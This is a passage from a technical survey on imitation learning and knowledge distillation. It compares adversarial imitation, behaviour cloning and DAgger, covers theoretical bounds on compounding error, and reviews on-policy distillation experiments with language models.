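By 2019, GAIL and AIRL had beaten behaviour cloning by wide margins when demonstrations were few. Ghasemipour and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that the adversarial methods match the expert's states as well as its actions. The other was that they use more mode-seeking divergences, which might lead a policy to imitate a few good trajectories well rather than cover all of them poorly.

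Forward KL makes it possible to separate the two, because it splits into a part for states and a part for actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Behaviour cloning minimises only the second term, whereas FAIRL aims to minimise both. Comparing them tests the effect of state matching without changing the direction of KL. FAIRL and AIRL both match states but use opposite directions of KL, so comparing them tests the effect of direction.

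The experts were policies trained on four simulated robots in MuJoCo. The learners received 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, with only every twentieth state-action pair kept, and each method ran with three random seeds. The table gives the average return over 50 test episodes when the policy took its most likely action instead of sampling one.

| Task | Cloning, 4 | AIRL, 4 | FAIRL, 4 | Cloning, 32 | AIRL, 32 | FAIRL, 32 |
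|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8043 | 7924 | 872 | 8347 | 8302 |
| Ant | 82 | 6024 | 6607 | 147 | 5984 | 6365 |
| Walker | 1804 | 3979 | 4297 | 726 | 4433 | 4807 |
| Hopper | 1435 | 3393 | 3379 | 2253 | 3425 | 3428 |

Both adversarial methods beat cloning in every comparison, including those with 16 demonstrations. On Ant with four demonstrations, FAIRL scored 6607 and cloning scored 82, although both minimize forward KL. A preference for mode-seeking divergences cannot explain that gap, so Ghasemipour and colleagues attributed the gain to state matching.

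The experiment does not show that the learner must match the expert's state distribution, because FAIRL also practised in the simulator and cloning did not. DAgger trains the learner on the expert's actions in states the learner reaches, and its objective has no term for matching states. With the 32-demonstration data, it scored 6978 on Ant and 8418 on HalfCheetah. Training in the states the learner reaches may therefore be enough, at least when an expert is available to label them.

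The second hypothesis remained open, because Ghasemipour and colleagues report that either AIRL or FAIRL can beat the other with enough tuning. FAIRL had a higher average in 9 of the 12 deterministic comparisons and in all 12 where the policy sampled its actions, which would seem to count against mode-seeking. The team searched 16 settings per method for each task and number of demonstrations, and the useful reward scales ran from 2 to 16 for AIRL and from 64 to 256 for FAIRL. In a further search on Ant, AIRL performed well over a wider range than FAIRL.

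Each expert was also a single trained policy, as in Ke and colleagues' MuJoCo tests. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that a proper test of mode-seeking needs experts with several distinct behaviours.

### How much the divergence matters once states match

Ni and colleagues compared the divergences more directly. Their method, f-IRL, matches the expert's distribution of states and ignores the expert's actions. It alternates between training a policy on the current reward function and adjusting that function with the exact gradient. Learning was slow on the locomotion tasks, so for those they mixed expert trajectories into the gradient, which made it inexact until the learner matched the expert.

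They trained with 1, 4 or 16 demonstrations and three seeds. The learners reached 90–94% of the expert's return on Hopper, 85–92% on Walker2d and 93–98% on HalfCheetah, whether they used forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon. Cloning never exceeded 16% on those tasks. The divergences gave clearly different results only on Ant. With one demonstration, forward KL reached 82% of the expert's return, Jensen–Shannon 77% and reverse KL 63%. With four demonstrations, all three were between 81% and 83%.

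f-IRL keeps a fixed reward function, so it can train a new policy when the environment changes. GAIL's discriminator cannot do this, because it outputs one half for every state-action pair once the policy matches the expert perfectly. Ni and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged ant and used it to train an ant with two legs shrunk and disabled. The new policy scored 141, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −30 for a GAIL policy trained on the healthy ant and moved to the damaged one. MaxEnt IRL, an older method that also learns a reward, did about as well as f-IRL, at 146.

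In *f-GAIL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) learn the divergence during training. They add a third neural network to the policy and the discriminator to represent $f^*$. Its structure keeps the function convex, and a shift after each update ensures that identical distributions have zero divergence. Training searches for the divergence under which the learner and the expert differ most, on the reasoning that a larger measured gap gives the learner more to correct. However, the two constraints do not fix the scale of $f$. Multiplying a valid $f$ by ten gives another valid $f$ and a divergence ten times as large, so the search has no true maximum, and its result must depend partly on the network and the length of training.

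f-GAIL still performed well. Across six tasks with varying amounts of data, it had the highest average return in 17 of 23 settings and tied for the highest in two more. Zhang and colleagues write that it outperformed every baseline, but in their detailed results a baseline scored higher in the other four settings. On Hopper with four demonstrations, for example, plain cloning scored 3129 and f-GAIL scored 2996.

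Their Walker results also show how hard it is to attribute differences in score to the divergence. With four demonstrations, f-GAIL scored 4448, Ke and colleagues' reverse-KL method 3577, GAIL 2728, and AIRL, which also uses reverse KL, 1327. The two reverse-KL methods differ by 2250 points, far more than the 871 points between f-GAIL and the better of them.

### When cloning catches up

The advantage of adversarial imitation over cloning depends on how much data the learner has and on how well the reinforcement learning works. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) gave every method the same tuning budget and ran five seeds on four simulated robots. Cloning beat GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL on three of the four robots. On Hopper, cloning scored 1006, while the best of the three adversarial methods scored 497.

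This is more consistent with the 2019 result than it may seem. Arulkumaran and Lillrank kept every twentieth pair from a dataset of a million steps, which left about 50,000. Doing the same with four demonstrations of 1,000 steps leaves about 200. A large dataset covers more of the states the learner will reach, so cloning is at less of a disadvantage. Arulkumaran and Lillrank's reinforcement learning algorithm was also weak on Walker2D, where it scored 536 with the true reward, about half the average return in the demonstrations. Their GAIL used AIRL's reward, so comparing the two did not test Jensen–Shannon against reverse KL.

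### Half a million agents

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), is the largest study of these design choices. They varied more than 50 choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with 11 demonstrations per environment. For each choice, they reported the 95th percentile of performance across random settings of the other choices, which is roughly the best result a user could expect after trying 13 configurations.

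FAIRL's reward did much worse than the others in the first sweep of more than 120,000 agents, so Orsini and colleagues left it out of their main experiment. The problem occurred mostly with off-policy reinforcement learning algorithms, which reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy. Limiting the size of the reward helped FAIRL a lot, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that the reward's exponential term caused the problem. Ghasemipour and colleagues had also used an off-policy algorithm, but with clipped logits and a search range chosen for FAIRL. Together, the two studies suggest that FAIRL can work but is hard to tune, and this difficulty is weak evidence about forward KL itself.

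Some of the apparent differences between rewards came from episode length. The proofs that link rewards to divergences assume that all episodes are equally long, but in five of the ten tasks an episode could end early, for instance when the robot fell over. A reward that is always positive, like $-\log(1-D)$, then encourages the learner to stay upright whether or not it resembles the expert, while one that is always negative, like $\log D$, encourages it to end the episode quickly. Without a correction, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues added an artificial final state that continues to give reward after the episode ends.

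They also found that a discriminator given only states did almost as well as one given states and actions. This supports the idea behind the state-matching hypothesis, that reward in these tasks depends more on the state than on the action. Rescaling the learner's sensor readings often affected performance more than the choice of reward did.

The best reward depended on whether the demonstrations came from trained policies or from people. With the correction for episode length, AIRL's reward was best in every environment with demonstrations from a trained policy. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail with a robotic hand, $-\log(1-D)$ was best. People behave less uniformly than trained policies, so their demonstrations may show both pausing to think and acting in the same state. The people also stopped when they considered the task finished, while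 the learner always had to continue for 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match them exactly.

Orsini and colleagues suspect that Jensen–Shannon did better here because it never exceeds log 2, so a state the learner cannot match adds only a limited penalty, whereas reverse KL can become infinite. If mode-seeking were the main advantage of adversarial imitation, reverse KL should have done best on human demonstrations, but it did not. This result is suggestive at most, because it comes from only two tasks, with episode lengths that the learner could not reproduce.

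## When small errors compound

A single mistake can take a cloned policy to a state unlike any in the expert's demonstrations, where further mistakes are more likely, so errors compound. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Language model researchers call this problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to prefixes that someone else wrote.

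### A quadratic bound and a linear one

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. A cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, averaged over the states the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+T^2\varepsilon$$

If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the chance of at least one mistake in an episode is at most $T\varepsilon$. An episode with a mistake has a total cost at most $T$ higher than the expert's.

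With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, the bound is 100 wrong steps, which is uninformative because the episode has only 100 steps. If the learner never recovers from a mistake, step $t$ is wrong with probability $1-0.99^t$, which adds up to an average of about 37 wrong steps per episode. If it recovers at once, the average is 1.

| Error rate $\varepsilon$ | Steps $T$ | Wrong steps, no recovery | Wrong steps, immediate recovery |
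|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 114.3 | 2 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the episode length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. At the higher rate, the number only triples, because most episodes already contain a mistake by step 100.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an intermediate case in sequence prediction from Kääriäinen (2006). The formula for this case matches a sequence with two possible values, where a slip makes every later prediction wrong until another slip makes them right again. With the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and 100 steps, the formula gives 28.7 mistakes.

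Their own remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

For a policy whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues prove that

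$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time, and each replacement adds at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree at that step. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound is linear in $T$, but if mistakes are permanent, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

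The two bounds also use different error rates. A policy that errs 1% of the time in the expert's states might err 10% of the time in its own, so putting the same $\varepsilon$ into both formulas can exaggerate DAgger's advantage. DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the best available policy fits the expert's answers in all the states collected during training, and the number of training rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

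In on-policy distillation, the teacher acts as the expert. Song and Zheng point out that this helps only if the teacher's predictions are reliable on prefixes the student wrote.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) classify imitation methods by which moments the learner has to match. A moment is the average of some function of states and actions, such as a car's average speed. If the learner matches the expert's average for every function in a class that includes the true reward, it earns the same reward as the expert. The learner can match functions of single steps, such as possible rewards, or action values, which give the total reward following an action.

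| What the learner matches | On whose states | What training requires | Worst-case loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | the learner's | a simulator or the real world | $\varepsilon T$ | GAIL |
| Action values | the expert's | recorded demonstrations | $\varepsilon T^2$ | behaviour cloning |
| Action values | the learner's | an environment and an expert to question | $\varepsilon uT$ | DAgger |

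In this table, $\varepsilon$ is the average mismatch per step that remains after training, so it depends on which moments and states the method compares. Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cliff that the expert never steps off. A learner that steps off it loses 1 point at every remaining step.

In this example, an episode lasts $T = 100$ steps and the mismatch left after training is $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If mismatch is measured in the expert's states, a learner can have this mismatch and still walk off the cliff at the start of 10% of episodes, because only the first of the 100 steps counts as a difference. It loses about 10 points per episode on average, which is $\varepsilon T^2$. If training compares rewards along the learner's own trajectories, every step at the bottom of the cliff also counts as a difference. The same mismatch then allows a fall in only about one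 episode in 1,000, for an average loss of 0.1, or $\varepsilon T$.

The cliff is equally dangerous in both calculations, but the linear bound requires a lower error rate. Swamy and colleagues prove that when mistakes are permanent, a classification error of $\kappa$ in a single state can produce a loss on the order of $\kappa T^2$, even if an expert labels the learner's states. To keep the loss linear in $T$, the learner's error rate must shrink in proportion to $1/T$, which is hard to achieve in practice.

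Recovery is easier in the other example, a loop. The loop contains a state that the demonstrations never visit, so a cloned policy may keep choosing the wrong action there. One correct action would return the policy to the demonstrated states, and an expert can supply that action. Interaction with an expert therefore helps most when the learner has left the demonstrated states but can still return to them.

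Matching rewards along whole trajectories also makes the search much harder. If each sequence of actions leads somewhere different, three actions at each of ten steps produce 59,049 possible trajectories. Matching action values involves choosing among three actions at each of ten given states, or 30 options in all.

### Why cloning need not compound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether cloning deserves its quadratic reputation. They analyse cloning with log loss, the cross-entropy of supervised fine-tuning, and assume that the expert is one of the policies the learner can represent. Their measure of error is the squared Hellinger distance,

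$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q)=\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2$$

This is another f-divergence, with $f(u)=(\sqrt u-1)^2$. It never exceeds 2, even when one distribution omits something the other includes. In the sky example it is 0.135 for the next word, but Foster and colleagues apply it to the probabilities of whole trajectories.

Let the total reward of an episode lie between 0 and $R$, and let $J$ now stand for expected total reward. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state,

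$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le 4R\,D_{\mathrm H}^2$$

If log-loss cloning chooses among $|\Pi|$ policies using $n$ demonstrations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the squared distance is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The episode length $T$ appears in neither formula. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.01$, the learner loses less than 1% of the maximum reward, whether an episode lasts 10 steps or 10,000.

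The proof shows that the loss is at most $R$ times the chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point in an episode. This chance is the same whether one measures it in the expert's states or the learner's, because the two are in the same states until the first departure.

This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a 1% error rate over 100 steps gives a 63% chance of at least one departure and allows up to 37 wrong steps on average. The classical calculation holds the error rate fixed as the task gets longer. But a longer demonstration also contains more examples of what the expert does, and if the same parameters choose the action at every step, each example helps with every step. The error rate per step can therefore fall as $T$ grows.

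The reward scale matters too. The next table shows how Foster and colleagues' bound on lost reward grows with $T$ for a fixed number of demonstrations.

| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total capped at a constant | no growth | proportional to $T$ |
| Up to 1 at every step | proportional to $T$ | proportional to $T^2$ |

DAgger can still do better when the policy has separate parameters for each step and mistakes are recoverable. If the parameters are shared and there is a reward at every step, no method can improve on linear growth for every class of policies, even if it can query the expert. A language model uses the same parameters for every token and often receives one reward for the finished response, so it belongs in the top-left cell.

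Text comes from a stochastic expert, however, because a prefix can have many continuations. For such experts, the upper bound on the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations required can grow with $T^2$, and querying the expert does not remove this worst case. With a single bounded reward for the whole response, the bound still does not depend explicitly on length.

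Experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider were consistent with this. When Foster and colleagues increased the episode length from 50 to 500 steps, the loss stayed about the same or fell slightly. In both settings, the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy.

In their language experiment, however, a small transformer that learned to close sequences of brackets in the right order lost more reward as the sequences got longer, with the number of demonstrations fixed. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer sequences require a more complex policy. The expert's network weights did grow with length, but weight size is only an indirect measure of complexity. The result fits the theory, because under the bound a policy can be harder to learn for longer sequences, but it makes the theory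 less reassuring in practice.

### When the model cannot represent its target

A language model of limited size cannot exactly represent whatever produced its training text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how this shortfall, called misspecification, affects the result. They compare the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with the best policy the model could represent:

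$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\mathrm H}^2(\pi,\pi_E)+\text{sampling error}$$

The distances again compare whole trajectories. The approximation ratio $C$ is 1 if training finds the best available policy, apart from sampling error. If $C$ grows with $T$, errors amplify.

| Training method | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|
| Best method with unlimited computation | constant |
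| Ordinary log loss, worst case | unbounded |
| Ordinary log loss, if the target never makes an action more than $W$ times as likely as the model does | about $T\log W$ |
| Log loss with repairs | about $T$, up to logarithmic factors |
| Any sum of separate per-token losses, worst case | at least proportional to $T$ |

Log loss can fail completely because, like forward KL, it becomes infinite when a policy gives zero probability to a response the target produces. Suppose one available policy matches the target except that it never writes a response the target gives one time in a million, and another is poor everywhere but can produce every response the target gives. With enough data the rare response will appear, and the poor policy will then rank higher under log loss. Rohatgi and colleagues fix this by mixing a little of the target's probability into the model's inside the logarithm. This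 requires the target's probabilities, which are available from a teacher model but not from a collection of text.

A ratio proportional to $T$ can matter a great deal. Suppose the best available policy has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the target and a response contains 1,000 tokens. Ignoring constants and logarithms, next-token training might reach a squared distance of 0.1. For a reward between 0 and 1, the difference in expected reward is at most the unsquared distance, so the upper bound on lost reward rises from 0.01 to about 0.32.

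The method with a constant ratio compares pairs of policies by the probabilities they give to whole trajectories, using a bounded function to limit the influence of any one trajectory. The training text therefore contains enough information to avoid amplification. However, the method is computationally impractical for large models because it has to solve a minimisation and a maximisation together.

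Rohatgi and colleagues also show that efficient algorithms probably cannot remove this difficulty in general. They study simplified language models with fixed features and a softmax output. If a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient algorithm for these models can achieve ratios such as $e^{(\log T)^{0.9}}$, which grow more slowly than any power of $T$. This result does not rule out a ratio of $\sqrt T$. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they give an algorithm that learns blocks of $K$ tokens and reduces the ratio to about $T/K$, but its running time and data requirements rise steeply with $K$.

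These limits have gaps. The proof that every per-token loss has a ratio of at least order $T$ uses separate parameters for each step and a misspecification of only $2^{-T}$, far smaller than a real model's, but a separate example that does not rely on such a small misspecification establishes the same growth for ordinary log loss. The cryptographic result does not apply when the learner can see the target's probabilities, as in distillation. The per-token limit covers at least one method that trains on the learner's own states, but Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid it.

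### Does next-token training have to drift?

Yann LeCun and others have suggested that error amplification is a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common version of the argument. If each token independently has probability $e$ of being wrong, the probability that an $n$-token answer contains no errors is $(1-e)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. At one error per thousand tokens, 37% of 1,000-token answers would be free of errors, but only 0.7% of 5,000-token answers would be.

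This argument assumes a constant error rate, so it does not involve compounding. It also assumes that any error ruins the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues object that only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the others become easier to predict as the text gets longer. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens could go wrong, the chance of an error-free answer would be 95%.

The theory also doesn't show that drift is inevitable. Foster and colleagues show that log loss need not amplify errors when the model can represent its target exactly. Real models cannot, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that log loss can amplify errors in that case, so amplification is a real risk for them. The harm depends on how large the mismatch is between the model and its target, and on whether the model can recover from a bad prefix.

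A written token stays in the prefix, but a model can still correct a mistaken calculation in the next sentence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction in a theoretical bound on generation, in which earlier mistakes speed up failure only once the meaning of the text so far puts the intended answer out of reach.

Error rates rose with length in several measurements. *LongProc* (2025) tested models on long procedures and used their accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to predict accuracy at greater lengths, assuming a constant error rate per entry. Models generally did worse than predicted, although Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the prediction on two tasks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks was nearly perfect up to a characteristic length, then fell faster than exponential decay.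 Its fitted accumulation factors ranged from 1.003 to 1.10, where 1 would mean independent errors, but several formulas fitted the data about equally well.

Rising error rates alone do not establish exposure bias, because longer tasks can be harder and models can handle long contexts poorly even when they contain no errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) separates these effects more directly. Accuracy fell later in long answers, and whether later statements were correct depended mainly on how correct the earlier text was. At a given level of prefix correctness, longer answers were still somewhat less accurate, but the loss was bounded. The estimate for length is less secure because it comes from a statistical adjustment, not from changing the length directly.

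## Distillation and the choice of training prefixes

DAgger needs an expert who can choose an action in any state the learner reaches. In distillation, the teacher model can fill this role because it can give next-token probabilities for any text, whoever wrote it. The trainer can therefore pair either direction of KL with either source of prefixes, and most of these pairings correspond to a method from robotics.

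### Robotics methods in text

| Robotics method | What it compares | Counterpart in distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | actions, by forward KL, in the expert's states | forward KL on the teacher's prefixes |
| DAgger | actions, by forward KL, in states the learner reached | forward KL on the student's prefixes |
| AIRL | state-action distributions, by reverse KL | reverse KL between whole responses, with the full gradient |
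| FAIRL | state-action distributions, by forward KL | almost the same as cloning |

The entry for DAgger follows Ghasemipour and colleagues, while Ke and colleagues assign DAgger to total variation. Both are possible because DAgger specifies which states to train on but not which loss to use. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the probability that the learner chooses a different action equals the total variation between their action distributions in that state. DAgger also keeps the states from earlier rounds, whereas on-policy distillation normally uses only the current student's responses.

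On-policy distillation usually minimizes reverse KL on the student's prefixes. AIRL also uses reverse KL, but distillation normally omits the part of AIRL's gradient that accounts for how an early token affects what happens later.

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) links off-policy distillation to forward KL and on-policy distillation to reverse KL for a student with several teachers. In that setting, the direction of the KL matters even if the student can represent any distribution. The student minimises average forward KL by matching the plain average of the teachers' distributions, and average reverse KL by matching their normalised geometric mean, which gives little probability to any output to which even one teacher assigns very low probability.

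### State matching in text is nearly cloning

FAIRL's place in the table follows from the chain rule. Suppose every response has $T$ tokens, and let $\pi_E$ be the teacher and $\pi$ the student. A language model's state is the whole prefix, so a state-action pair is simply the first $t$ tokens of a response, for some $t$ between 1 and $T$. Its probability in the state-action distribution is $1/T$ times the probability of writing those $t$ tokens. For each prompt,

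$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(y_{\le t})\,\|\,\pi(y_{\le t})\big)$$

Each term on the right is the sum of the next-token divergences for tokens 1 to $t$, averaged over prefixes the teacher wrote. Token $k$ contributes to every opening of length $k$ or more, and there are $T-k+1$ of those. Collecting the terms gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{T-k+1}{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_{<k}\sim\pi_E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<k})\big)\Big]$$

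Off-policy distillation with forward KL minimises the same sum with equal weights. In a 100-token response, state matching gives the first token a weight of 1, the fiftieth 0.51 and the last 0.01. The weights can affect which solution a limited student reaches, but both objectives use only the teacher's prefixes, and both are zero only when the student matches the teacher. If FAIRL did much better than cloning on text, the reason would have to be finite data, the discriminator or the optimisation.

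A robot's state usually doesn't record how the robot got there. A car that swerves and returns to its lane is back in a state the expert visits, so its states can resemble the expert's even when some of its actions don't. For a robot, the weighted sum is therefore only an upper bound on the state-action divergence. A language model can't return to the expert's states this way, because every word it writes stays in the prefix.

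The same calculation for reverse KL gives the same weights, with the average taken over the student's prefixes. This is why AIRL resembles reverse KL between whole responses.

### What the gradient leaves out

Two methods from 2023 set the pattern for language models. GKD, short for generalised knowledge distillation, comes from *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. It lets the trainer choose both the divergence and the fraction of responses the student writes. MiniLLM minimises reverse KL between whole responses. Song and Zheng give its ideal gradient as

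$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_E)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t (R_t-1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],\qquad R_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_E(y_{t'}\mid x,y_{<t'})}{\pi_\theta(y_{t'}\mid x,y_{<t'})}$$

$R_t$ sums the disagreement from token $t$ to the end of the response, so a token is penalized partly for later disagreement it leads to. GKD and most later methods keep only the disagreement at token $t$. They do this with a stop-gradient, which treats the prefix the student sampled as a constant during differentiation.

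A two-token response shows the resulting bias. Teacher and student both choose the first token evenly between A and B. After A the student matches the teacher, but after B it cannot, and a reverse KL of 1 remains. The shortened gradient leaves B at 50% because the student already matches the teacher at the first token. The full gradient lowers B to 27%, which reduces the total reverse KL from 0.5 to 0.38. The student learns to avoid B because it matches the teacher poorly afterward, even though the teacher chooses B half the time.

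The full gradient is harder to use. According to Song and Zheng, MiniLLM mixes teacher and student probabilities when it samples responses, and corrects for their length. Without one of these measures, reverse KL could keep falling while the student learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless text. They also describe γOPD, which discounts later disagreements. Counting them in full produced very large gradients and a rapid loss of entropy, and an intermediate discount worked better. The stop-gradient is a reasonable simplification, because DAgger also treats the collected states as fixed while it fits the expert's answers, and its bound still holds.

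A different stop-gradient can do much more damage. To save memory, many trainers use only the teacher's probability for the token the student sampled. They divide it by the student's probability to get $u$, then use $-f(u)$ as a reward that reinforcement learning treats as a constant. But the reward depends on the student's probability, which changes with every update. *OPD+* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correct multiplier for each sampled token is $uf'(u)-f(u)$. The table compares the two multipliers for "grey" in the sky example, which the teacher writes 40% of the time and the student 10%, so $u=4$.

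| Divergence | Multiplier with a constant reward | For "grey" | Correct multiplier | For "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\log u$ | 1.39 | $\log u-1$ | 0.39 |
| Forward KL | $-u\log u$ | −5.55 | $u$ | 4 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $-\tfrac12\left[u\log u-(1+u)\log\tfrac{1+u}{2}\right]$ | −0.48 | $\tfrac12\log\tfrac{1+u}{2}$ | 0.46 |

For reverse KL, the two multipliers differ by a constant, which doesn't change the average gradient. For forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, the constant reward makes the student write "grey" less often when it should write it more often. The forward-KL row repeats a problem from robotics, where $-u\log u$ is FAIRL's reward and $u$ is the f-MAX reward that Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected.

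Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested both versions with Qwen3 students on competition mathematics and on a tool-use task with 68 test problems. With a constant reward, students trained with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon performed worse than before training, and their tool-use scores fell to zero. With the correct multiplier, average mathematics scores rose from 38.4% to 46.4% for forward KL and 48.9% for Jensen–Shannon, while reverse KL reached 49.0% with either multiplier. On tool use, the correct multiplier gave scores between 59% and 62% for all three divergences, up from 24.6%. These scores come from the best checkpoint in each run.

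Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor record of other divergences entirely to the wrong multiplier. This is too strong, because methods like GKD compare full next-token distributions and differentiate the whole sum, so the error doesn't arise in them.

### From research method to standard recipe

*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes a very simple version of on-policy distillation inspired by DAgger. The student writes a response, the teacher computes the probability of each token, and the reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Each token is credited only with its own reward. Thinking Machines also tried including the rewards of later tokens and saw no improvement.

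The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 60% on the 2024 AIME problems after fine-tuning on 400,000 responses from a larger model. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimated that further fine-tuning would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth of the computation of fine-tuning if the teacher's responses already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to write them. The saving is uncertain because nobody ran the longer fine-tuning.

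Qwen's developers had compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Starting from a model that scored 55.0% on the same problems, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

A second experiment used the method to restore a skill that further training had weakened. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

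Ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's own responses did not have this effect, and it lowered the model's instruction-following score at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on it shifts the model a little, and the fixed responses no longer come from its current policy.

On-policy distillation has since become a common stage in the training of large reasoning models. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2026) cites its use in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2-Flash, and also studies a model from Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, which includes such a stage. But the usual comparisons with fine-tuning change several things at once. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the two methods differed in the source of the prefixes, the direction of KL and the information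 the teacher supplied.

### Changing one choice at a time

Piskorz and colleagues separated these choices. They first trained a separate 8-billion-parameter teacher for each of three tasks, so that the students had something to learn from it, and then trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students to match the teachers. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They ran every combination of two prefix sources, two directions of KL and two learning rates, which set the size of each update, with three seeds per combination. The loss used the full next-token distributions, which avoids the OPD+ error.

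The source of the prefixes made little difference to the best result. Averaged over the three tasks, the best accuracy was 72% with the student's prefixes and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL scored 71–73% with either source and either learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

Some of the averaged results varied with the training settings. On the medical questions, forward KL on the student's prefixes scored 67.0% at the low learning rate and 55.7% at the higher one. Reverse KL on the teacher's prefixes scored 5.7% at the low learning rate, but 27.0% when the teacher sampled its responses more randomly. Both reverse KL figures varied widely between seeds.

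Earlier studies had reported that on-policy training causes less forgetting of old skills and smaller changes to the model. Piskorz and colleagues measured forgetting on seven unrelated benchmarks and counted the weights that changed by less than one millionth.

| Learning rate | Average score on other benchmarks | Weights that barely changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | changed by at most 1.3 points | 85–90% |
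| 0.00005 | fell by 11.2–14.0 points | 52–60% |

Both rows cover both prefix sources and both KL directions. On Countdown, Piskorz and colleagues tried a wider range of learning rates, and training on the teacher's prefixes caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison. Forgetting was also avoidable, because forward KL reached its best accuracy at the low learning rate.

Learning rates may also explain some of the earlier findings. A 2025 study found that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. Piskorz and colleagues looked up the learning rates used to train the models in that study. The median was 0.000005 for the models trained by supervised fine-tuning and a tenth of that for those trained by reinforcement learning or preference tuning.

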